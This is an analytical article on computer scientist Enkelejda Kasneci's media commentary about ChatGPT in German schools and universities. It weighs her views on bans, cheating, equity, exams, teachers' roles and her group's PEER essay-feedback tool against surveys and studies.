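# Enkelejda Kasneci's media commentary on ChatGPT in German schools and universities

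## Who is Enkelejda Kasneci, and what public statements are on record?

Enkelejda Kasneci is a computer scientist at the Technical University of Munich (TUM) who studies how people use technology and learn with it. In early 2023 she coordinated a paper by 23 researchers on what ChatGPT and similar programs could mean for education, and German media began interviewing her often on the subject. She has commented publicly on whether schools should ban ChatGPT, how they should treat cheating, and what would happen to teachers' work.

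Kasneci studied computer science in Stuttgart and took her doctorate at the University of Tübingen in 2013. According to the CV on her chair's website, TUM's *Prof. Dr. Enkelejda Kasneci*, she stayed in Tübingen as a postdoctoral researcher, headed the Perception Engineering Lab from 2015, and was professor of human-computer interaction from December 2019 to July 2022. She specialises in eye tracking, in which cameras record where a person is looking and software uses this to estimate what they are paying attention to. In 2021, before ChatGPT was released, she co-wrote papers on whether machine learning could be used to assess how engaged pupils are in a lesson, including one that used videos of their faces, and another paper on classrooms in virtual reality.

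In 2022 Kasneci moved to TUM, which had just founded a Chair of Human-Centered Technologies for Learning in its School of Social Sciences and Technology. She also became director of the new TUM Center for Educational Technologies, which develops and tests teaching methods that use new technology. In December 2024 TUM gave her and the psychologist Tina Seidel its highest scientific award for establishing the center.

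Kasneci's group also builds software for schools, including PEER, a free web tool that uses a language model to give students feedback on essays. TUM lists outside funding for this line of work: €225,000 from the Roland Berger Foundation for a project on generative AI and equity in education, and €600,000 from the foundation IT-Stiftung Esslingen for a laboratory on AI in education. Kasneci therefore has first-hand knowledge of the tools and a professional interest in schools adopting them.

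### ChatGPT arrives in German schools

ChatGPT is a chatbot that the US company OpenAI released on 30 November 2022. It runs on a large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to generate text. A user types a question or an instruction in ordinary language, and within seconds ChatGPT returns an essay, a summary or a worked answer.

That unsettled schools, because much of what they mark is text that pupils write without supervision. A speaker at a German Ethics Council event (Deutscher Ethikrat, 2023) recalled the first reactions a year later. Because a program could write a presentation or solve an exercise in seconds, the speaker said, term papers, talks and tests could not go on as before, and some people hastily asked whether schools had to forbid it. The speaker added that it soon became clear a simple ban would not work.

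Germany's sixteen federal states set their own school policy, so no single authority could decide how schools should handle ChatGPT. *KI und der Bildungsauftrag von Schulen* (2026) quotes the school ministry of North Rhine-Westphalia, which issued guidance on text-generating AI in February 2023 and described itself as the first in the country to do so. The ministry wanted to give schools confidence in handling the tools and encouraged them to teach how such programs work, what they can do and what risks they carry. Kasneci gave her first interviews in the same weeks, when most teachers had no official advice.

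### The position paper

*ChatGPT for Good?* by Kasneci, Sessler and colleagues (2023) (hereafter "the position paper") brought Kasneci into the debate. It first appeared on 30 January 2023 as a preprint, a version released before journal publication, two months after ChatGPT was released. LMU's *New article on ChatGPT and the influence of large language models* (2023) announced its publication in the journal *Learning and Individual Differences* on 10 March, less than six weeks after the preprint. The journal volume is dated April 2023.

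TUM's press office attributed the paper to more than 20 scientists at Munich's two large universities, TUM and the Ludwig-Maximilians-Universität (LMU). Of the 23 authors named in the journal version, 13 worked at TUM and nine at LMU, but one worked at Tübingen. Their fields are education, the social sciences, computer science and data science. Kasneci's own degrees are in computer science, but much of what she later said about teaching in interviews drew on this paper, which she had written with education researchers.

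Kasneci and colleagues assume that large language models are "here to stay", despite bans in some communities and regions. They discuss benefits and challenges from the perspectives of students and teachers. Among the benefits, the models could create teaching material, increase student engagement and interaction, and personalise learning. Kasneci gave examples a week later in *ChatGPT can lead to greater equity in education* (2023), an interview with her own university, TUM. A pupil could ask for alternative wordings of a clumsy passage. Someone revising for an exam at home could have the program set questions and focus on their weak points, which a teacher with a full class can rarely do.

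*ChatGPT for good?* argues that teachers and students need to understand the technology, including its limits and its "unexpected brittleness", meaning that it can fail where nobody expects it to. It also calls for school systems to have a clear strategy and for lessons to center on critical thinking and fact-checking. The paper lists biased output, the need for constant human oversight, and misuse as further challenges, all familiar from other uses of AI. It argues that if schools handle these problems sensibly, the problems can become teaching material and introduce students early to the biases and risks of AI.

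That "if" matters because the benefits the paper says the models could bring depend on training, strategy and supervision that schools mostly did not yet have. A skeptic could agree with the paper about both the benefits and the requirements and still conclude that schools should wait.

The paper is also an argued overview, not an experiment. It did not compare pupils who used ChatGPT with pupils who did not, or measure whether anyone learned more, which would hardly have been possible when the product was two months old. Kasneci acknowledged this gap in the TUM interview, saying that researchers still had to deliver more robust conclusions about how language models affect learning, how to use them in a given setting and when they would be ready. Her statements from early 2023 about better learning are therefore expert forecasts that the paper does not prove.

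### The interviews and articles

TUM published that interview, *ChatGPT kann zu mehr Bildungsgerechtigkeit führen*, in German on 6 February 2023 and in English the next day. It is her fullest statement from this period. An unnamed interviewer asked Kasneci eight questions, starting with New York's ban on ChatGPT in schools and moving on to language learning, homework and teachers' workload. Her main claim, which is also the title, was that ChatGPT can lead to more educational equity (*Bildungsgerechtigkeit*), meaning a fair chance to learn whatever a person's background, school or disability. She argued that anyone with internet access could learn with such a tool, however poor the schools in their country, and that people who struggle to express themselves in writing, for instance because of a disability, could participate more fully in society.

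Two features of the text limit how far it can be relied on. Kasneci answers nearly every question with "we", so it is often hard to tell a personal opinion from the shared view of the 23 authors. The English version also makes slightly stronger claims in places. In TUM's German version, Kasneci says that everyone with internet access will be able to learn with the tool "in Zukunft" (in future), but the English version omits those words.

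The table covers this interview and the other pieces that Kasneci's chair lists on its website. Where no publication date has been found, it gives the best estimate.

| Date | Outlet and title | Form | Text available |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 February 2023 (German), 7 February 2023 (English) | TUM, "ChatGPT can lead to greater equity in education" | Interview by the university | Full text |
| No date found; probably early 2023 | wissen.de, a German reference website, "Wie ChatGPT Schule und Lernen verändern könnte" (How ChatGPT could change school and learning) | Interview | Title and one quoted sentence |
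| No date found; probably 2023 | BR24, the news service of Bavaria's public broadcaster, "Kann ChatGPT Schule ersetzen?" (Can ChatGPT replace school?) | Video interview | Title and a short quotation |
| No date found; probably 2023 | *Rotary Magazin*, "Mehr Chancen als Risiken" (More opportunities than risks) | Cover-theme article | Title and a one-sentence summary |
| No date found | *SPIEGEL*, a weekly news magazine, "ChatGPT an Schulen und Hochschulen: Welchen Platz hat KI in Unterricht und Lehre?" (What place does AI have in teaching?) | Interview | Title |
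| No date found; probably 2023 | *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung* (FAZ), a daily newspaper, "KI in der Schule: Enkelejda Kasneci über Potential und Risiken" (AI in school: Kasneci on potential and risks) | Probably an interview | Title |
| Probably between May and July 2023 | *Handelsblatt*, a business daily, "ChatGPT: Wie der Chatbot die Schule revolutioniert" (How the chatbot is revolutionizing school) | Probably a feature article | Title and a short summary |
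| Issue 2/2026 | *didacta*, an education magazine, "Between Hype and Reality" | Interview by Roman Eisner | Summary by TUM |

The date estimates rest mainly on the order of the chair's news page, where TUM puts the newest items first. The entries for wissen.de, BR24, *Rotary Magazin* and *Handelsblatt* are all below an award from a 2023 conference, so they are probably no later than that year. The *didacta* entry is just above a report of a conference in June 2026, which suggests that the chair announced the interview that summer. The exact days remain uncertain because the list is not always in order and a chair may post an item some time after it is published.

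The wissen.de interview may not be a separate statement. TUM quotes one sentence from it, about using such tools to soften each child's weaknesses and bring out the strengths, and the same sentence appears word for word in the German TUM interview. People seldom repeat a sentence of that length exactly, so it was very likely copied from one text to the other. Usually the website would copy from the press release, because universities issue releases for others to reuse. However, only one sentence is known to match, and the chair's list places the wissen.de piece below the TUM interview, which may mean it is older. Until someone compares the full texts, it is safer to count the two interviews as one statement.

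TUM does not name the outlet for an interview that the chair calls "AI Assistants Are Definitely Disrupting Education", and describes it only as a conversation about an AI tutor for German essays and the future of AI in schools. Every other 2023 media piece on the chair's news page has a counterpart in the CV, which leaves the CV's *SPIEGEL* and FAZ entries as candidates. The FAZ is more likely, because its entry falls between *Rotary Magazin* and *Handelsblatt*, the same position the interview has on the news page. This inference rests on the order of two web pages and needs checking against the newspaper's archive, so the table does not count the interview separately.

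The chair lists the *Handelsblatt* piece as an interview. However, finance4uuu's *Artificial intelligence in the classroom?* (2023), which appears to be an English translation of it on an anonymous blog, is a feature in which Kasneci is one of several experts. That text is dated July 2023 and mentions US government proposals from May, so the table gives a date range. The translation is too garbled to use as evidence of what Kasneci said.

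The source for 2026 is better but still indirect. TUM's *Between Hype and Reality* (2026) describes the *didacta* interview in detail, covering the state of school equipment, the risks of using AI too early in learning and teacher training. It paraphrases Kasneci throughout rather than quoting her, so TUM chose which points to include and emphasize.

The two most substantial texts, one from each end of the period, therefore both come from Kasneci's employer. The chair also chose which press pieces to list, and in the CV, TUM lists them under the heading "Outreach (selection)". Radio conversations, regional newspaper articles, pieces that quote Kasneci in passing and less flattering coverage could easily be missing. The lists contain no press interview that clearly falls between the summer of 2023 and the *didacta* issue, but Kasneci continued to speak in public, for example at Stanford in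 November 2023 and on a panel about AI in university teaching in November 2025.

A limited search found no interview with an independent outlet outside Germany. The closest match, *Position paper on ChatGPT outlines opportunities for schools and universities* (2023) on the science news site phys.org, is a reprint of the English TUM interview, credited to the university. Kasneci also appeared with Aldo Faisal, a professor of AI and neuroscience at Imperial College London, in *Global discourse series "One Topic, One Loop"*, but TUM runs that series.

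## Should schools and universities ban ChatGPT because students can cheat with it?

Kasneci's answer in February 2023 was no. In the first question of the TUM interview, the interviewer told her that New York's school district, the largest in the United States, had banned the use of ChatGPT, though the district's actual restriction was narrower.

### What New York blocked

City officials confirmed the block on 3 January 2023. Chalkbeat's *NYC education department blocks ChatGPT on school devices, networks* reported that it applied only to the education department's devices and internet networks. Students could still open ChatGPT on their phones or at home, and schools could request access to study the technology. A spokeswoman told Government Technology that the department had imposed the block in December at the request of schools. That was within about a month of ChatGPT's release.

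Many teachers worried about cheating, but the department did not give it as a reason. It cited concerns about the safety and accuracy of the content and about harm to learning, and argued that quick answers do not build critical thinking or problem-solving skills. A month later, Kasneci cited the same two skills to argue the opposite, saying that schools should ask how far their existing teaching developed them.

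On 18 May the district's schools chancellor, David Banks, wrote in *ChatGPT caught NYC schools off guard* that "knee-jerk fear" had overlooked what the technology could do for students and teachers. He added that the district had never prohibited ChatGPT entirely, but had put it on the same restricted list as YouTube and Netflix. *180 Degree Turn* (Klein, 2023) reports that the district reversed the block that month and announced an AI Policy Lab on 4 October to guide its approach.

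Kasneci therefore reached the district's later view about three months before the district did. The district's change of view does not prove her right about learning, because Banks described promising classroom uses but did not compare results with and without the block. He also still called the initial caution justified.

### Can a ban keep the tools out?

Kasneci called a ban the wrong approach and "the easy way out" ("zu bequem", or "too comfortable", in TUM's German version). She argued that language models are a milestone that nobody can undo and that they will get better, so schools have to learn to use them constructively. She said that if they do, people who have been disadvantaged so far stand to gain a great deal.

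This argument combines two independent claims, that a ban cannot make the tools go away and that disadvantaged people would lose an opportunity.

The best evidence on the practical claim comes from the United States. In a 2026 survey of teenagers by Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that studies children's use of media, 44% of those who used AI for schoolwork had found a tool blocked on a school network or device. Of these, 59% switched to a personal device, so about a quarter of all the teenagers using AI for schoolwork had bypassed a block. The other 41% did not report switching, which suggests that blocking may reduce use somewhat, but it does not end it. Blocks also do not seem to come with much teaching, as only 27% of teenagers said a teacher had ever talked with them about using AI safely.

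Kasneci's practical claim is well supported as an argument against relying on a ban alone, but it does not settle whether students should use ChatGPT for a particular task. Schools still keep calculators out of some arithmetic tests, even though every phone contains one, because they want children to practice. A teacher can enforce such a rule in a supervised lesson, whatever students do at home. Kasneci did not discuss such limited rules in the interview.

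In early 2023, German school authorities were cautious for a different reason, data protection. Middendorf (2025) quotes the first official advice in *Der didaktische Minderwert und der didaktische Mehrwert von KI*, a paper on where AI detracts from teaching and where it adds to it. North Rhine-Westphalia could not recommend using ChatGPT in lessons on students' own devices or through their own accounts. Baden-Württemberg told teachers not to instruct students to use it and not to set work that required it.

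Kasneci gave bolder advice in the same weeks, telling all teachers to try the tools and explore them with their students. A teacher in either state could have demonstrated ChatGPT at the front of the class, but could not easily have done much more. Kasneci said that providers had to take data protection very seriously, but she did not say what teachers should do until providers did so.

### Does access make education fairer?

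Kasneci expected the tools to help people whose schools are poor and people who have difficulty writing. ChatGPT will narrow the gap between disadvantaged students and those who already do well only if the disadvantaged students can use it and gain more from it.

Kasneci has a reasonable case on access. Middendorf points out that well-educated parents have always been able to help their children with graded homework, putting other children at a disadvantage. A chatbot open to everyone evens this out in a way. He does not accept that as a solution, because students would still hand in work that isn't their own. He sees more promise in a well-designed AI tutor equally available to all students, for instance through a school's learning platform.

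It is much less certain whether weaker students gain more. Ipsos' *KI an europäischen Schulen* (2025), the German report on a survey of 12- to 17-year-olds for the Vodafone Foundation, warns that the digital divide, the differences in people's access to digital technology and in how they use it, could widen. Students start from unequal positions, which can strongly affect their chances of acquiring AI skills. The report does not claim to have measured a growing gap.

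By 2026 Kasneci was giving a similar warning. According to TUM's summary of her *didacta* interview, she said that students with strong prior knowledge and a supportive environment are more likely to use AI productively, while those without the basics may be more tempted to let it do the task, which could widen educational inequality. A news item from her chair at TUM instead describes a divide between students who have access and those who do not. The interview summary is probably the better guide to what she meant, because it is more detailed and explains how the inequality could grow.

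This substantially qualifies the 2023 claim without withdrawing it, since Kasneci had said only that ChatGPT *can* lead to more equity. But she had also presented internet access as enough for anyone to learn with the tool. In the 2026 account, access without basic knowledge could leave weaker students further behind, so she called for systematic teaching of AI literacy (how AI tools work, where they fail and how to use them responsibly), ideally before or by secondary school. The summary does not mention her other example, people who struggle to write because of a disability, and the new argument does not weaken it.

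Evidence from Kasneci's group gives some support to the hopeful view. TUM reports that among students who revised essays with feedback from PEER, the weaker writers improved most. But PEER comments on text the student has already written, so this result does not carry over to a general chatbot that will write the whole essay.

### Cheating and the comparison with Wikipedia

When Kasneci told TUM that AI might help teachers correct schoolwork, the interviewer objected that students might have had ChatGPT write that work to get better grades. She conceded that nobody can be certain students do written homework without help. But the discussion reminded her of the early debates about Wikipedia, when people feared that students would copy most of their homework from the internet. She argued that now, as then, schools have to teach children from elementary school onwards not to rely on a single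 website, to check information and to back it up with sources.

The comparison is a useful reminder that schools have survived an earlier scare about copying. Adam Stevens, a history teacher in Brooklyn, made the same point about Google when Chalkbeat asked him about New York's block on ChatGPT.

The comparison with Wikipedia is weaker as an answer to cheating. A teacher who suspects that a paragraph comes from Wikipedia can search for a sentence and find the original. ChatGPT produces new text for each request, so there is usually no original to find. It also answers the exact question set, whereas a student copying from an encyclopedia has to find the right article and fit it to the task. Middendorf thinks it is hardly possible to prove AI use from the submitted work, despite much well-meant advice on how to spot it. He writes that questioning the student in person could work but would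 take far too much time in everyday teaching.

Kasneci's remedy also addresses a different problem from cheating, since checking sources helps students who trust wrong answers. A student can check every fact in someone else's work and still cheat by handing it in.

Her second argument addresses cheating more directly. If a text program can write the answers for an exam, she said, this also reveals something about the quality of the exam. Schools should therefore look at their teaching methods and whether these develop critical thinking and problem-solving.

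This is convincing for unsupervised work. Once a program can write a good essay, a good grade for a take-home essay no longer shows what the student can do, and whoever sets the task has to change something. Stevens went further and blamed the way schools grade. He told Chalkbeat that teachers had trained students to chase points on a marking scheme, and that ChatGPT is a threat if the points are what matters.

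In a supervised exam, however, students cannot use ChatGPT to cheat, even if it could pass the exam. Stoppe (2023), in *Sprachmodelle im Schulunterricht*, a guide for teachers in Saxony-Anhalt, notes that ChatGPT passed the mathematics paper of the Bavarian Abitur, the exam at the end of secondary school, with a grade of "good". This does not show that the paper was a poor test of what an 18-year-old has learned, just as a calculator does not discredit a test of mental arithmetic. Kasneci also predicted that the tools would keep improving. If they do, they will pass more exams, including good ones, and a pass will reveal less about an exam's quality.

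### Objections to using ChatGPT in class

Some critics object to ChatGPT in school even when nobody cheats. Stoppe cites Uwe Ebbinghaus's FAZ article "ChatGPT in der Schule ist Zeitverschwendung" (ChatGPT in school is a waste of time). The article's web address refers to Ralf Lankau on the dangers of ChatGPT in school, so the view is probably his. Lankau is a professor of media at Offenburg University of Applied Sciences and a longstanding critic of digital teaching.

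In an essay, Lankau (2023) argues that computers only calculate, that they have no consciousness, will or intentions, and that they can neither reflect nor decide for themselves. He objects to blurring the line between people and machines. Kasneci would probably accept much of this. In a remark to the broadcaster BR24 that TUM quotes, she called ChatGPT an automation tool that had learned from a great deal of data. She still expected it to be a "gamechanger" in education. Lankau's premise is a good reason not to leave judgments about children to a program, but it does not make the program useless. A tool can point out that the tense changes halfway through an essay without understanding the essay, and Kasneci described this kind of feedback in 2023.

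Middendorf's objection is more useful because it distinguishes between uses. He asks whether AI replaces the effort a task is supposed to demand or adds to it. A chatbot replaces that effort when it does the homework or supplies the ideas for a presentation. Asking for comments on finished work can help, provided the student thinks about the comments and does not simply accept them. Whether a use is harmful also depends on the lesson. Having a machine draw a graph is fine if the lesson is about interpreting data, but harmful if students are supposed to be practicing graphs.

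By that test, one of Kasneci's 2023 examples is ambiguous. She suggested that ChatGPT could offer students alternative wordings. This may help a student who has written a draft and compares the versions, but in an exercise on finding the right words, ChatGPT would do the exercise for them. Middendorf also cites an experiment by Bastani and colleagues in which almost 1,000 high-school students used a tutor based on GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, in mathematics lessons. Versions that gave solutions directly, without safeguards to make students work through the problem, harmed their learning.

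In 2023 Kasneci rejected the worry that language learning would suffer, saying that such tools could promote an understanding of language. In a 2025 survey by the Robert Bosch Foundation, which Middendorf summarizes, most teachers were however critical of AI's effects on students' writing, creativity and critical thinking, although they saw opportunities in individual support.

By 2026 Kasneci was naming similar dangers herself. TUM's summary lists three that she sees when students use AI without careful educational design:

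- deskilling, in which people lose abilities they had or the abilities weaken;
- skill skipping, in which students use AI to bypass a step of learning they have not yet mastered;
- cognitive offloading, in which they hand the thinking to a tool, here before they have built up the understanding themselves.

Kasneci advises students to acquire the basic knowledge and skills first, and to use AI afterwards to revise, compare, get explanations and reflect. For example, they should learn how to write an essay before they ask an AI system for feedback on one.

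This answers much of Middendorf's objection, and the two now largely agree. It also narrows Kasneci's own argument about exams. She wants students to learn to write a school essay unaided first, even though ChatGPT can write one, so a task can be worth setting even if a machine can do it. The summary doesn't include a way for teachers to enforce this order at home, where a student can ask for the finished essay first. Middendorf suggests that teachers stop grading out-of-class work that AI can do, apart from practical projects. Students would then have less reason to submit a chatbot's text, and those who still did would find at the next test in class that it had not prepared them.

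### Exams at universities

At universities the answer depends heavily on the type of exam. Dirk Heckmann, a law professor at TUM and a member of the Bavarian Constitutional Court, set out the legal position on 6 March 2023, a month after Kasneci's interview. In his slides, *ChatGPT und das (Prüfungs-) Recht* (Heckmann, 2023), he asked whether universities should forbid, tolerate or allow ChatGPT.

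| Type of exam | Heckmann's view of a ban |
|---|---|
| Written exam in the room, oral or practical exam | Unproblematic |
| Remote exam | Problematic to monitor and enforce |
| Remote exam with open books | The same, and control may be harder still |
| Take-home work such as term papers, presentations and theses | Almost impossible to control; the university must also define which technical help is allowed |

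Heckmann concluded that a university may, in principle, ban AI text generators in its exams. But outside the exam room, a general ban is not enough, and the rules have to state exactly which help is forbidden because it would defeat the purpose of the exam.

He also objected to the alternatives. If a university ignores the use of ChatGPT, students cannot know what the rules are, and German law requires the state to act predictably. Allowing ChatGPT without restriction would violate the principle of equal opportunity in some types of exam. He proposed redesigning exams and adapting the regulations. He planned a seminar for that summer in which students would produce a presentation with ChatGPT, document their prompts and its output, check the facts and add sources.

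Heckmann's concern about equal opportunity is in tension with Kasneci's case for equity. He warned that tolerating ChatGPT might be unfair because it evens out differences in ability. Kasneci thought it was good that the tool could help people who struggle to write express themselves. Both can be right, depending on what the exam measures. Help with phrasing may be fair in a physics report but unfair in a writing test, which is why Heckmann wanted rules for each kind of exam.

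Kasneci's published remarks on university exams are more limited. Her 2023 comment about exam quality was general and came in an exchange about school homework. In November 2025 she joined a panel on AI in university teaching at a symposium in Munich, with experts from Harvard and University College London. TUM lists academic integrity, AI literacy and new teaching formats among the topics but does not report what she argued.

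### German schools in 2026

dpa-AFX's *Umfrage* (2026) reported on 1 September that almost all older students in Germany already use AI, for homework, presentations and going over lessons. Rhein-Zeitung's *Umfrage* (2026), on the same survey, gives their ages as 16 to 19. In the surveys from 2024 and 2025 that Middendorf compared, about a quarter of young people used AI to do homework. Those surveys included younger children and asked different questions, so the figures do not show precisely how fast use has grown. Middendorf also suspects that some students did not admit to using AI.

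Bitkom, the association of Germany's digital industry, surveyed 502 students aged 14 to 19 by telephone in early 2025. According to heise online's English report, *Bitkom*, 80% wanted to learn at school how to use AI, but only 55% were taught this.

Schools have been slower to set rules. In October 2026, Bitkom's *7 Prozent der Lehrkräfte haben schon ungeprüft Noten durch KI vergeben* (2026) reported that 57% of teachers had clear rules on AI at their school, and that 70% thought students' use of it could hardly be controlled. Bitkom's *Schule und KI* (2026), published that August, describes schools as divided into two groups by their equipment and their staff's digital skills. Bitkom's members sell digital technology, so it has an interest in schools buying more of it.

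Official policy has nonetheless moved toward Kasneci's position. In October 2024 the education ministers of the federal states adopted joint recommendations on AI, which cover learning, exams, teacher training, legal questions, and access and equal opportunity. The change from worry to active support took less than two years. Middendorf attributes it partly to better knowledge and perhaps also to the fact that students and teachers were already using the tools.

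Some states now supply their schools with a chatbot. In August 2026 Saxony-Anhalt introduced AIS.chat, which was developed for education and runs within the European Union. Bildungsklick's *Sachsen-Anhalt führt AIS.chat an Schulen ein* reports that students can use it to work through material step by step or to simulate a conversation with a historical figure. The state's education minister, Jan Riedel, said that children should understand that a convincing answer can still be wrong, and that no technology can replace their own thinking.

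A state chatbot partly addresses the early worries about data protection and unequal access. It also fits Kasneci's 2026 call for tools designed for education instead of unstructured use of public ones. But it cannot stop students from having ChatGPT write their essays at home.

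## What would teachers do once students use AI?

In Kasneci's account, AI takes on work that teachers rarely have time for, and teachers keep the parts of education that depend on people. She outlines these roles across the 2023 TUM interview and the 2026 *didacta* interview, though her press statements contain no list of duties.

In 2023 Kasneci named three uses for AI: giving feedback on essays, setting practice questions and helping teachers correct schoolwork. She gave correcting only one sentence and didn't specify whether the AI would mark mistakes, write comments or propose a grade.

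Kasneci's comments on teachers' role come mainly from 2026. According to TUM's summary of the *didacta* interview, she regards good education as "a deeply social, pedagogical, and human task", even in the age of AI. She observes that teachers already use AI to prepare lessons and create materials. The summary doesn't mention any decisions that teachers should never hand over to AI.

Ayla Çelik of the education union GEW told Bieber (2026), in an interview for *Ergeben Hausaufgaben überhaupt noch Sinn?*, that most teachers see AI as a tool for time-consuming routine work and know that their job goes far beyond correcting students' work.

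Correcting essays is hard to classify, though. Checking thirty of them for commas is routine, but a teacher who reads them also learns which students have not understood the book. If AI reads them instead, the teacher needs another way to find out. Neither the TUM interview nor the summary of the *didacta* interview addresses this.

### What teachers were told to do in 2023

When TUM's interviewer asked what schools would need in order to use ChatGPT well, Kasneci listed several conditions:

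- firmer research on the effects of language models;
- teaching concepts that cover more than the tool itself, and further training for teachers;
- providers that take data protection, security, bias, intellectual property and transparency very seriously.

The interviewer pointed out that this would take time and asked what teachers should do meanwhile. "Try out these tools!" Kasneci replied. "Discover them together with your students." Her only condition was that they keep a critical perspective.

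So she wanted teachers to start before anyone had met the conditions. That is reasonable for a lesson in which a class tests a chatbot together, because students who have seen it produce a made-up fact are more likely to check its other answers. Starting early is harder to justify for regular use of AI in marking, where a mistake affects a student who may never notice it.

A few months later, in the *Handelsblatt* feature, she apparently called for a thorough overhaul of the curriculum because teaching was too fragmented, and expected AI to make it easier to connect subjects. A class might study an 18th-century poem together with the politics, economy and culture of its time. Education ministers would have to make sure that all teachers knew the basics of AI. The German original has not turned up, and the garbled translation on finance4uuu supports only the gist of these remarks.

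The poem is a good example of what a chatbot can do for a teacher, since few teachers of German are also economic historians. But schools divide knowledge into subjects partly because of timetables, syllabuses and the way they train and assign staff, and AI changes none of these. Kasneci's demand for basic training was the more practical of the two proposals.

Teachers should also design assignments that a language model cannot complete alone, for instance by tying them closely to the course material. They should try each assignment on a model before giving it to students.

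### How PEER comments on an essay

Kasneci's group put its idea of AI feedback into practice with PEER, which went online in February 2023. She is the project's principal investigator, according to TUM's *PEER*. In a 2023 paper also titled *PEER*, Seßler, Xiang, Kasneci and colleagues explain how it works.

A student enters the topic, the type of essay, the school year and the type of school, then types in the essay or uploads a photo of it. PEER inserts all this into two different prepared instructions for a language model to analyze the essay and respond as a teacher would. The student picks the more useful of the two sets of comments. The instruction that produced it gains points under the Elo system, which is used to rank chess players, and PEER uses higher-scoring instructions more often. The student can revise the essay and ask for new comments as many times as they like.

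The highest-rated instructions told the model to act as a friendly teacher and described the type of essay. These ratings measure what users like, which may differ from what teaches them most.

Slides by PEER's lead developer, Seßler, in *KI-gestütztes Schreiben* show an early example of the tool's feedback. A child had written a story about a boy, a squirrel and a dragon. The feedback, in German, first praised the child's imagination and then made three suggestions, each with a rewritten sentence. One was to add more detail, changing "The boy went into the dragon's mouth" to "The boy took a close look at the dragon's mouth and then went in." The feedback closed with praise for the story's ending.

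That is friendly, specific and quick. Another suggestion was worse. PEER advised avoiding repetition and replaced a cave guarded by a dragon with "the dragon's cave". The child's sentence had no repetition, and the new version lost the detail that the dragon was guarding the cave.

PEER fits Kasneci's later advice to write first and ask for feedback afterwards, but it supplies finished sentences that the child can copy. A teacher might instead have asked what the boy saw in the dragon's mouth and let the child write the sentence.

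Teachers who tried PEER, some of them with their classes, found it easy to use, respectful and fast. They told Seßler and colleagues that some comments were too general, such as "use more adjectives", and that the feedback sometimes contained small grammar mistakes. The developers suggested that teachers could use the comments as a first draft of their own. Teachers would still read the essays under this proposal, which is more specific about sharing the work of correction than anything in the 2023 interview.

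### What a year of PEER data shows

The group that built PEER also ran the largest study of it. In *Democratizing Writing Support with AI*, a paper for the AI conference AAAI 2026, Bühler, Bueno and Kasneci analyzed 23,650 texts that users submitted voluntarily between December 2023 and November 2024.

PEER did not track individual users, so the researchers used software to find texts that were similar enough to be drafts of the same essay. This left 18,741 separate essays, and users had resubmitted 2,800 of them at least once. OpenAI's model o1 scored every draft of those 2,800 overall and on criteria such as the introduction, the conclusion and spelling. In an earlier study by the group, o1's overall scores had a correlation of 0.74 with those of 37 teachers, where 1 is a perfect correlation.

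Between the first and last drafts, the average overall score rose by 0.067 points on a five-point scale. About 19% of the essays improved, 67% kept the same score and 13% got worse. Conclusions improved most, by 0.138 points. The gains were largest for essays that started badly:

| Overall score of first draft | Essays | Average change |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 (low) | 225 | +0.39 |
| 3 (medium) | 819 | +0.21 |
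| 4–5 (high) | 1,643 | −0.04 |

The study had no comparison group of students who revised without PEER, so Bühler and colleagues say they cannot claim that PEER caused the gains. Some students would have improved anyway by rereading their work or asking a teacher. Bühler and colleagues also warn that using AI both to give the feedback and to judge the result could bias the scores. An essay revised to follow one language model's feedback may well get a higher score from another model.

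The figures for weak drafts need particular care because an AI's scores vary somewhat from one reading to the next, and a draft can score low partly through bad luck. On a second scoring the luck tends to even out, so the weakest drafts would rise on average and the strongest would fall even if nobody had improved anything. The table shows this pattern, but it could also arise because weak drafts have more obvious faults to fix and strong ones have little room to rise. Without a comparison group, nobody can tell how much of the 0.39 is real improvement.

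Students who write weak first drafts are not necessarily disadvantaged, and the researchers had no data on family background. Most submissions came from academic secondary schools, and the great majority of users were in Bavaria. The average gain was 0.083 points at academic schools and 0.034 at lower secondary schools, but the difference was no longer significant once the researchers allowed for first-draft scores and other factors. The study therefore gives only weak support to Kasneci's argument about equity.

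Controlled trials provide better evidence that AI feedback can improve a revision. Bühler and colleagues cite a trial by Meyer and colleagues with 459 tenth-graders at German academic schools. Students who received AI feedback revised better than those who received none, though the effect was small, about a fifth of a standard deviation. *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions* (2026) tested a division of work closer to the one Kasneci's group proposed for teachers. In a university course with 354 students, teaching assistants reviewed AI suggestions before giving feedback, and their students revised better than those who received feedback from humans alone. None of these studies shows that students will write a better essay next time without help.

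PEER also ran on GPT-3, which is now several generations old, so a current model would probably give better comments. Better comments may not bring more users back, though, and only 15.5% went through more than one round of feedback. The share who revised is probably higher, since some students may have improved their essays without uploading them again. But in a study of 14,236 students that Bühler and colleagues cite, 48% changed nothing even though they had been asked to revise.

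The best argument for Kasneci's division of work may be that AI can comment on every essay in a class within minutes, but many students will ignore the comments unless someone persuades them that revising is worth the effort.

### Training and a say in the tools

By 2026 Kasneci wanted teachers to have permanent structures in which they could keep learning, experiment and reflect, according to TUM's summary of the *didacta* interview. She saw no need to redesign teacher education completely, but she thought one-off training at university was not enough because AI changes so fast.

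She also wants teachers to help design educational tools, so that their classroom experience shapes the products. PEER is a modest example: teachers who tried it reported faults, and the developers aimed to use their reports in the next version. Companies have less reason to listen if schools can only accept or reject a finished product. Both proposals also take working time, and the summary does not specify which lessons or duties teachers would give up for them.

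### What German teachers do in 2026

Teachers have taken up AI quickly. The Philologenverband, an association of mainly academic-school teachers, surveyed 1,205 people in North Rhine-Westphalia. *Gefühlter Zwang zur Nutzung*, the association's October 2026 press release carried by bildungsklick, reports that only 8% used no chatbots, compared with 54% in 2023. About 45% used them daily or several times a week. The survey may have attracted people with strong views on AI, so the exact figures matter less than the trend.

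Kasneci's 2023 prediction that AI would make teachers' work easier has partly come true. In the same survey, 55.6% said it made their work somewhat or much easier. But 39.3% expected AI to raise the amount and quality of work demanded of them, and 30.4% worried that their work would become more intense. Kasneci would presumably hope that teachers spend the time they save on worksheets with students, but schools may expect them to produce more worksheets instead.

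Her call for continuous training also addresses a real gap. Junge Welt's *Lehrer nutzen selten KI, befürchten Nachteile* (2025) reported that 62% of teachers in a national survey felt unsure about using AI tools. In October 2026, Bitkom found that half felt overwhelmed by AI. Bitkom's *Lehrkräfte geben sich gute Noten* (2026), published two weeks earlier, reports that 64% rated their own digital skills as good or very good, yet almost a third feared they could not keep up with technology. Only about a quarter wanted further training in AI. Offering courses may therefore not be enough, especially if teachers have to take them in their free time.

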